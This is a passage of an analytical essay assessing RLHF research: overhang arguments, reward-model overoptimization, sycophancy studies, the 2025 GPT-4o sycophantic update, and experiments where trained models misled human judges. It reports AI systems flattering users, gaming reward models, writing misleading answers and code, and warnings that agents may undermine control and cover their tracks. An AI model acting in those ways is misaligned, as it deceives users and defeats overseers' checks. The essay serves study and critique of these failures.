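This rests on his belief that most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only then can they study serious problems directly. A week at that stage is therefore worth more than a week years earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that with RLHF the world has 400 early weeks and then 100 weeks with nearly dangerous systems, while without RLHF it has 407 early weeks and 97 late ones. Avoiding RLHF then delays danger by four weeks, but it replaces three late weeks with seven early ones. That is a net loss for safety if a late week is worth more than about two and a third early weeks.

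Even Christiano expected these effects to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down. A commenter asked whether it would be better still for developers to agree not to rush when they reached that stage. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would help safety on balance, since reckless developers could use it too.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people can use this argument to excuse almost any acceleration. Someone who wants to speed up one input to AI can always assume that another input will limit progress later. Christiano had used the argument for RLHF and for investment in training, and separately for language model agents, warning that neglecting them would leave "dry tinder" for a sudden burst of progress. Ngo argues that if safety researchers speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness for this reason, hardly anything is left to slow progress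 later.

He also thinks it ignores the simplest model of progress, in which earlier work lets people do more later. Christiano had himself argued that AI would gradually take over more of the work of improving AI, which would make early gains compound.

Hardware availability was the strongest remaining limit, since companies cannot build chip factories quickly. But Ngo argues that the huge growth in investment has weakened this limit too. He also points out that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. If it can, using up spare hardware early would not have prevented a sudden acceleration. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks people who do can't consistently rely on the overhang argument.

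Ngo gives an example of how convenient the argument can be. He remembers Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would help relieve a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the hardware supply. This is a good reason to distrust people who make the argument when it suits their business, but it does not show that the argument is false.

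A commenter under the essay defended a narrower version of the argument, which is compatible with early work making AI arrive sooner. The commenter argued that if AI reaches a given level of ability earlier, the world will have less computing power at that point, so further progress will be slower. This would hold even if AI improved itself through software alone, because it would have less hardware to run on. The commenter admitted that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument by persuading people to invest in more hardware.

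That exception matters a great deal for RLHF because ChatGPT was such a demonstration. Habryka's $10 billion figure counts against the overhang defense, since the more hardware companies bought because of ChatGPT, the less reason there is to think that an early release made later progress more gradual.

The argument has also lost support among people who used to find it plausible. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF in his reply to Ngo, but said that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who had once found the hardware overhang argument extremely convincing, thought recent events were reasonable evidence against it. They thought that delaying the language model boom by four years would not have made later progress much faster, even with the better chips available by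 then.

Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says he can't reason reliably about consequences on that scale. But the overhang argument is now too uncertain to justify discounting most of the harm from any acceleration that RLHF caused. The argument is more convincing for research that quietly reveals hidden abilities than for a product that set off a race.

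### A possible link to reasoning models

The 2023 estimates included RLHF's effects through ChatGPT and investment. They left out any help that building RLHF systems gave developers in training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tillman (2026), writing for the research organization Forethought, thinks that adopting long chains of thought has probably sped up progress in AI's general abilities. If RLHF led developers to adopt them sooner, the 2023 estimates are too low.

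The timing makes a link between RLHF and reasoning models plausible. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023, little more than half a year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI saw the first results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models. By then OpenAI had several years of experience running reinforcement learning on large language models, and reasoning models use the same kind of algorithm. Pachocki also calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants" and says that progress on alignment has generally been closely intertwined with progress in AI as a whole.

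But Pachocki does not say that the reasoning project used RLHF's software or staff, or that it would have taken longer without them. OpenAI also had experience with reinforcement learning from other work. Pachocki says that projects in robotics and self-play, where a system learns by competing against itself, helped persuade the company around 2017 to invest in much more computing power. Researchers from those projects could have applied reinforcement learning to language models even if nobody had developed RLHF.

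Even a small contribution could matter if it brought forward a change that speeds up all later progress. Suppose that reasoning models made AI progress 1.5 times as fast, and that experience with RLHF brought them forward by three months. In those three months, AI would make as much progress as in four and a half months at the old speed. The extra month and a half of progress would take one month at the new speed, so AGI would arrive about four weeks sooner. That equals Christiano's highest estimate for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF brought reasoning models forward by only a week, AGI would arrive a little over two days sooner.

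## What building RLHF taught about its failures

If RLHF research sped up AI at all, its defenders have to show what safety gained in return. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answers mostly that researchers have to build basic methods before they can work productively on the problems those methods leave unsolved. Before anyone had trained a capable model on human approval, nobody had seen such a model learn to fool its judges. He argues that most audiences find warnings about unseen failures like this unconvincing, especially when existing systems misbehave in more obvious ways.

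Building RLHF also helps researchers choose what to work on. According to Christiano, much of the older alignment research matters only if learning from human feedback takes an impractical amount of data. He says this research also covers problems that RLHF solves and misses the important ways in which RLHF fails.

He adds that debate and recursive reward modeling use the same ingredients as RLHF, above all a reward learned from an expensive judge, and that engineering skill carries over even to very different methods. He complains that Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice, even when they are little more than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. In his experience, people can build complicated systems in small steps. Safety researchers who avoided anything commercially useful would get little practice at this.

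These claims are easier to assess by looking at particular discoveries. A discovery best supports Christiano's case if nobody had predicted it before 2018, it required RLHF on large models, and it led to a fix.

### How far to trust a reward model

OpenAI's summarization team had run into overoptimization by 2020. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have taken too many comparisons, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

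As training went on, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average drift from the starting model. The constant a describes how much quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the gains fade. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the weight on the drift penalty.)

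With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 at d = 2.7, and falls to 0.98 at d = 5. At d = 7.4 it is back to zero, where it was before training, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. A developer who watched only the small reward model's score would see steady progress throughout.

Larger reward models had a lower b and about the same a. If b falls to 0.4 in the example, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes later, at d = 4.5. Gao and colleagues found a similar formula for generating n answers and picking the best, with d in place of ln d. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

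The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose developers divide training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the first example, splitting training into two rounds raises the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short. The result is consistent with the earlier Atari experiments, in which lasting exploitation appeared only when the feedback had stopped.

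Other results were hard to predict. In this setup, the drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers suspected other settings might change this. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score after about the same drift as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model any sooner. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

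The worry is much older than RLHF. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces it to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Gao and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that proposed remedies. The new knowledge was the shape of the curve and how it changes with the size of the reward model. Getting it required large language models and a reward model trained on real human comparisons, but not a chatbot with millions of users.

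The practical result was advice to delay the decline by using larger reward models, more comparisons and fresh feedback. This advice may apply beyond RLHF, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods.

A riddle in Gao and colleagues' appendix illustrates the experiment's main weakness. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. The small reward model gave its highest score to a sponge among 10 answers, to a tornado among 100, and to a pothole among 30,000. The gold model rated the tornado far lower, but it rated the pothole above the sponge. Because the researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth, they could not detect errors that both reward models shared or measure the harm done when human judges prefer the wrong answer.

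### Why assistants agree with their users

Sycophancy is a failure of that second kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

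To find the cause, the researchers analyzed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the effect was small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had clearer weaknesses. The researchers wrote persuasive answers that agreed with a user's misconception, selecting the best from thousands of attempts. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

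Even so, Sharma and colleagues could not attribute sycophancy to reward training alone. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy, but picking the best of several answers with the same reward model reduced others.

How strongly human judges favor agreeable answers depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. The more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with judges from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, and they point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a failure. But when users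 made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why a small preference in the data can still have a large effect on the trained model. In the notation used earlier, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

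Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree with it. Every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises agreement from 30% to 76%. If the corrections score 0.2 higher instead, agreement falls to about 5%. When the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

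Shapira and colleagues then measured which case is more common. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy if the reward model scores corrections higher.

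RLHF is also not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training, including those that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

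Whether researchers anticipated sycophancy depends on how specific a prediction has to be to count. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might manipulate them. Sharma and colleagues partly credit a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra for the more specific hypothesis that training on human judgements would teach assistants to seek approval in unwanted ways. Researchers could have found deference to users in base models without RLHF, but they needed real preference data and reward models to learn how training amplifies it.

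Shapira and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy this way when picking the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their version, which aims to change the model's other behavior as little as possible.

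### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released to the public a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

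OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more detailed explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. A modest change in the weights alone can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal.

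Thumbs-up ratings come from the same people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer an answer that shares it. OpenAI's update is consistent with this but can't confirm it, since OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the positive results.

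Sharma and colleagues had published their study of sycophancy a year and a half before the episode, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Developers learned from the episode how a mix of rewards behaves in a real product, which would have been difficult to learn on a small scale. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests, planning an optional trial phase for some updates, and treating problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch.

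This supports Christiano's point about practical experience, because published research did not protect users until a company built the lesson into its procedures. But it also means that knowing how RLHF fails has limited value if developers act only after an accident.

### Wrong answers that look right

A more serious worry is that RLHF makes mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

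For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The programming experiment had no reward model, so it was not RLHF in this report's sense.

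Training barely improved the models' accuracy, yet people approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They also made more mistakes:

| Task | Wrong outputs that people judged correct, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
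| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the model arguing about stories invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the simple tests people tried. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

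These figures became much less persuasive after *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examined the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could not check the answers. Because the model in training usually could not work out the right answer either, it could increase its reward mainly by sounding more convincing.

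Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the stories and the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could read the full stories, gave the reward model the stories too, and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept their other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but may not fully explain why it got worse.

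They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models lacked information by design, because real judges often have incomplete information too. The original paper did not mention this.

The human results still fairly describe the models that Wen and colleagues trained, which did fool people more often, but they are weak evidence that RLHF normally has this effect. Recursive reward modeling was meant for cases where the model knows more than its judge, whereas on most of the stories in this experiment neither had the necessary information.

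The danger was already visible in 2017, in the robot hand that only appeared to grip an object. Wen and colleagues studied it in models with 7 billion parameters, small by 2024 standards, so they did not need a commercial RLHF system. The main remedy they discuss is AI assistance for human judges, such as critics and debate, and they say researchers should test it on errors that are actually misleading.

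### Automatic graders and agents

Replacing human judges with AI ones does not remove the incentive to please the judge. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions emphasizing it and another suppressing it, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to maximize the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasizing instructions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. When the values were picked at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

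They also found a larger effect that required no training. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Changing how developers collect preferences would therefore not remove every cause of sycophancy.

The stakes are higher for agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. In September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano wrote that developers currently use reinforcement learning to train agents to maximize reward. He said it had long seemed theoretically possible that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that are merely correlated with reward. He thought recent incidents suggested that the danger was no longer just theoretical, and he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce it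 to an acceptable level.

Christiano's statement weakens the case that researchers gained useful experience from building RLHF. He says that theory had anticipated the problem and that years of practical work have not solved it. He is also describing reinforcement learning in general, including training on automatic checks, so researchers could have encountered the problem without human preference data. However, Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model may be predicting human preferences accurately when it rewards a wrong answer, whereas an automatic check that does so has been badly specified, and its designers can try to correct it.

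### Fixable flaws and fundamental ones

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems with RLHF into two groups. They call 13 tractable, meaning that developers could reasonably deal with them while still using RLHF, and ten fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a different method. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

The tractable problems include careless or unrepresentative labelers, deliberate sabotage of the data, and judges who cannot see everything relevant. The robot hand belongs in this group. The fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to judge, models that mislead their judges, and models that exploit an imperfect reward. Even a perfect reward would not be enough, because a model might learn some other goal that happened to earn the same reward during training.

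Some of the fundamental problems come from the form of the feedback. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to the user. Another kind is worth 10, but judges recognize its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to rank it higher. More comparisons of the same sort would only reinforce this error.

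A single reward function also cannot easily represent the preferences of people who disagree. Casper and colleagues note that current methods treat disagreement among judges as noise, so the learned reward favors the majority.

"Fundamental" describes what a solution would require, not how much damage the problem does. Sabotage by a labeler is on the tractable list, but it could do much more damage than the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, which is on the fundamental list even though developers manage it every day.

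Overoptimization is fundamental by this classification, but Gao and colleagues' results help developers postpone it. Sycophancy is on both lists, as a bias that choosing judges better might reduce and as a way of misleading people. The GPT-4o update was closer to the first kind, because OpenAI could recognize the flattery once it looked at how people were using the model. So far, experience with RLHF has produced more fixes for failures that people can recognize than for those they can't.

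### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some safety researchers object that RLHF teaches models to avoid only what looks bad. Harmful behavior that looks fine would remain, while the visible signs that might have alerted people would disappear. Companies could then feel safe without having solved the underlying problem.

Christiano accepts that some outputs look fine but are bad. He replies in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that researchers can still study models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, which produces more realistic failures. Gao and colleagues used two reward models as the judges. Wen and colleagues used hurried readers as the weak judge and relied on answers that other people had verified without a time limit for the stronger check.

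He also doubts that leaving superficial problems in place would force anyone to find a deeper solution, because developers could fix most of them with cruder methods or adopt RLHF later, when it would be easier. This is plausible, since OpenAI quickly patched GPT-4o's behavior with new instructions before it had restored the older model.

The reply works better for researchers than for the people who decide whether to release a product, because RLHF can make a failure easier to study in a laboratory but harder to notice before a launch. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a system on it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the same mistake can pass through both. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and launched it partly because the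 users in its trial liked it.

### Whether imitation would be safer

Another objection is that a model trained only to imitate people is safer than one trained to earn reward, because its training does less to encourage exploiting its judges. Casper and colleagues describe how reward could encourage mild power-seeking, such as a question-answering model learning to steer users away from topics on which it tends to score badly. They also note that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, and that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

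Christiano thinks the objection is probably wrong when the two models are equally useful, though he is uncertain and says the question needs experiments. Equal usefulness matters because supervised fine-tuning alone usually produces a less helpful assistant. Developers might need a larger and more capable model to reach the same usefulness, which could bring its own dangers.

The evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the summarizer trained by imitation made many more factual errors than the one trained on comparisons. Yao and colleagues found that models gave in to objections even when supervised fine-tuning was their only training after pretraining. But Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from. None of these experiments compared equally useful models, and they measured factual errors and sycophancy,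 not whether a model would seek power or hide its actions.

Christiano also argues that if RLHF has its own dangers, people are far more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping nobody uses the method. This is hard to dispute, since other developers could reinvent it. But understanding the dangers helps only if it comes early enough and developers act on it, and by 2026 he was warning that developers were not doing enough to keep agents under control.

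## What insiders say about why the work was done

Christiano defends RLHF partly by saying that he worked on it to make later methods possible. People who were there can report who did what and which reasons they gave. They are less reliable about whether those reasons motivated them, and they know little more than outsiders about what would have happened if they had refused to do the work. Most also spoke after ChatGPT had made the subject contentious, when some had a reputation to defend or a grievance to air.

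### Reasons given before and after ChatGPT

Statements from before ChatGPT's release are the most useful, because people did not yet have to account for its effects. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on". He hoped it would be strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. The remark appears in Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*.

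In mid-2022 a reader asked the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra why safety-minded people worked on RLHF, given that it might teach models to deceive. Cotra gave the reasons as she understood them. Human feedback seemed better than training a model only on rewards that a program can compute, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hoping it would become helpful once it was smart enough. Researchers also needed human feedback to work before they could test debate or recursive reward modeling, and they needed a realistic baseline to compare those methods with.

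The first hope has had limited success, since developers now do much of their training with automatic checks. The point about baselines has held up better. Sam Marks of Anthropic repeated it in his reply to Ngo, arguing that if debate seemed to work, researchers who had skipped RLHF could not tell whether the debate itself had helped or just the human labels.

Cotra added that many of these researchers, including Christiano, agreed that human feedback alone was likely to lead to an AI takeover. She thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining it.

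Christiano gave his own account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after the launch. He says he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes" for its fundamental problems. Cotra had already said much the same, so Christiano is unlikely to have invented the reason afterwards. But Cotra may have learned it from him, so the two accounts may not be independent.

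He also gives a reason that has little to do with later methods. He thinks it would be unwise to hold back RLHF to slow AI down, because that would mean deliberately leaving AI systems worse at doing what people want. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones, which might keep taxes low but would probably make the taxes people do pay more harmful.

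### How "alignment research" lost its meaning

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw parts of this history himself. In his August 2026 account, *What just happened?*, he argues that safety researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the previous decade, and that "alignment research" stopped being a useful name for work that makes AI safer.

He says the engineering that Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei went on to do immediately departed from the theories of 2018. In his view, little distinguishes the RLHF papers from "what a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". As an example, he says Christiano's arguments for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers on language models all added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

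The example is weaker than it looks, because the 2018 amplification paper already stated an expectation that the method would be combined with a learned reward function in many important applications. The resemblance is also weak evidence of purpose, because someone who only wanted better products and someone who wanted to reach recursive reward modeling would both have started by getting a model to learn from human comparisons.

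OpenAI's next research is more informative. Its researchers trained models to summarize books in pieces and to criticize summaries, which fits the stated plan better than it fits a plan to improve products quickly. Ngo, however, knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, which he does not name, and says that neither went very far.

In the comments, he describes how the meaning of "alignment research" broadened. Before joining OpenAI, Christiano did theoretical work that dealt directly with the alignment problem. He then worked on RLHF to make more research of that kind possible, and people came to see RLHF as a central example of alignment research. Amodei argued for scaling up language models because RLHF researchers needed stronger ones, so people came to see scaling as a contribution to alignment too, even though it was an effort to build more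 powerful AI.

Ngo makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. He says its researchers invented an assistant so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He also objects that "safety" came to include keeping chatbots from saying offensive things, which he calls "brand safety".

Christiano wrote in a 2023 essay that people should reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. People were still making that association in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation cited his "foundational work" on RLHF alongside his leadership of alignment research, and Axios described his career in the same way in *OpenAI adds AI safety official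 to its board*.

### Who pushed for larger models

The histories agree on much of what people did. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, after pushing to scale up its predecessors. In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that his team struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Ngo quotes this as evidence that the safety team wanted scale for its own research.

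Mallaby also credits Irving with bringing the race to DeepMind. Hassabis thought language had limited value because it lacked a connection to the physical world. Irving argued that language contains the knowledge of people who do have that connection. He knew, but could not say openly, that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, and he told his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led Sparrow.

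If Mallaby is right, Irving, a safety researcher, brought the case for scaling from OpenAI to its main rival, DeepMind. That makes his move look more important than anything in the RLHF papers. But Mallaby's account is a historian's reconstruction, and DeepMind would presumably have noticed GPT-3 anyway when OpenAI published it in 2020.

Accounts differ on whether Christiano supported aggressive scaling. Mallaby writes that he, Amodei and Irving favored it, and that it became the "starting gun" of a destabilizing race. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company while Irving supported it. Neither Mallaby nor Ngo quotes a document from the time on this point. Christiano may well have opposed the decision and still contributed to the result, since his later estimate of how much he sped up AI includes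 his work on training early language models.

Ngo withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author of the paper.

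Another reply to Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of Christiano's program, had praised OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper because its researchers expected the method to break down under heavy optimization and measured how much it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight.

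Memories of private conversations are harder to check. In 2023 Habryka recalled that Christiano used to doubt RLHF would matter much commercially, because if it did, more capabilities researchers would be working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF sooner or later, but this doesn't address whether he had doubted its commercial importance. Habryka mentioned that some of their discussions had taken place online, but neither of them quoted one.

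### What people did not say at the time

Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He once downvoted a critical post about the safety community and AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he now calls his past self "sycophantic". In the comments, he said he deserved little credit for leaving the company, since the breakup of his team was the main reason he left.

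These admissions are unflattering, which makes Ngo more believable about his own motives. They tell us less about Christiano or Irving, who may have had different motives. Ngo also has a position to defend, because he now works on the theoretical foundations of agency and wants talented people to join him. One commenter pointed out that his contrarian views had earned him a lot of status, so he might be following incentives too.

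Public statements from the laboratories have a different problem. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote under *What just happened?* that, from 2018, the company guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and turn the conversation to health or climate. Changing this reportedly took months of internal lobbying, with resistance mostly from middle managers rather than the top of the company.

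DeepMind's early silence about catastrophic risk is therefore poor evidence of what its researchers believed. Talking about the danger could damage a person's standing, which also complicates the suspicion that people there used safety as an excuse for building AI. The former employee would not say much about the distrust between laboratories, explaining that the old communications training was still too ingrained.

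When Christiano announced in September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board, readers asked whether in 2021 he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred former employees from disparaging the company. He confirmed that he had and that he had never addressed it publicly. He also said that he held no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined the government's AI standards center.

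Christiano wrote his 2023 defense of RLHF less than two years after signing that agreement, so readers had reason to wonder what he had left out. But in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that it was reasonable to consider ChatGPT's release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", which is some evidence that the agreement did not keep him from criticizing the company. Ngo's complaint is about the earlier period when Christiano worked at OpenAI. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from those years, only an endorsement of its safety team, and he thinks this let people treat Christiano's reputation as support for the company's whole strategy.

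Christiano's board appointment revived that argument. Ngo said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity, and he expected the new role to discourage Christiano from speaking openly. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behavior they can verify from outside.

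### Whether they meant it

Ngo thinks many safety researchers persuaded themselves that the work they wanted to do was also good for the world. He does not claim that most of them lied. Part of his evidence is that their arguments had convenient gaps. He gives the example of Christiano's essay on the impact of RLHF, which did not mention ChatGPT until Christiano added a footnote much later. This is true of the essay, but Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments as soon as Habryka raised it.

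Ngo also recalls colleagues at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than the company's work on reinforcement learning. He doubts that they meant it, because he thinks people who were really afraid of reinforcement learning would not have pioneered RLHF. But RLHF involves very little reinforcement learning compared with the text prediction that comes before it. A person could sincerely fear agents that learn everything from reward and still accept a little reinforcement learning on a model already trained on human text.

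WebGPT is better evidence for his view. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, on the theory that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety researchers joined. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wrote in the comments that he had told everyone involved at the time, before WebGPT led to ChatGPT, that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact".

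The same researcher had studied overoptimization instead. He no longer believes the argument for how that work would help alignment, but he is confident that it did not advance capabilities. He thought Ngo's account captured much of what had happened, but said it did not describe his own reasoning.

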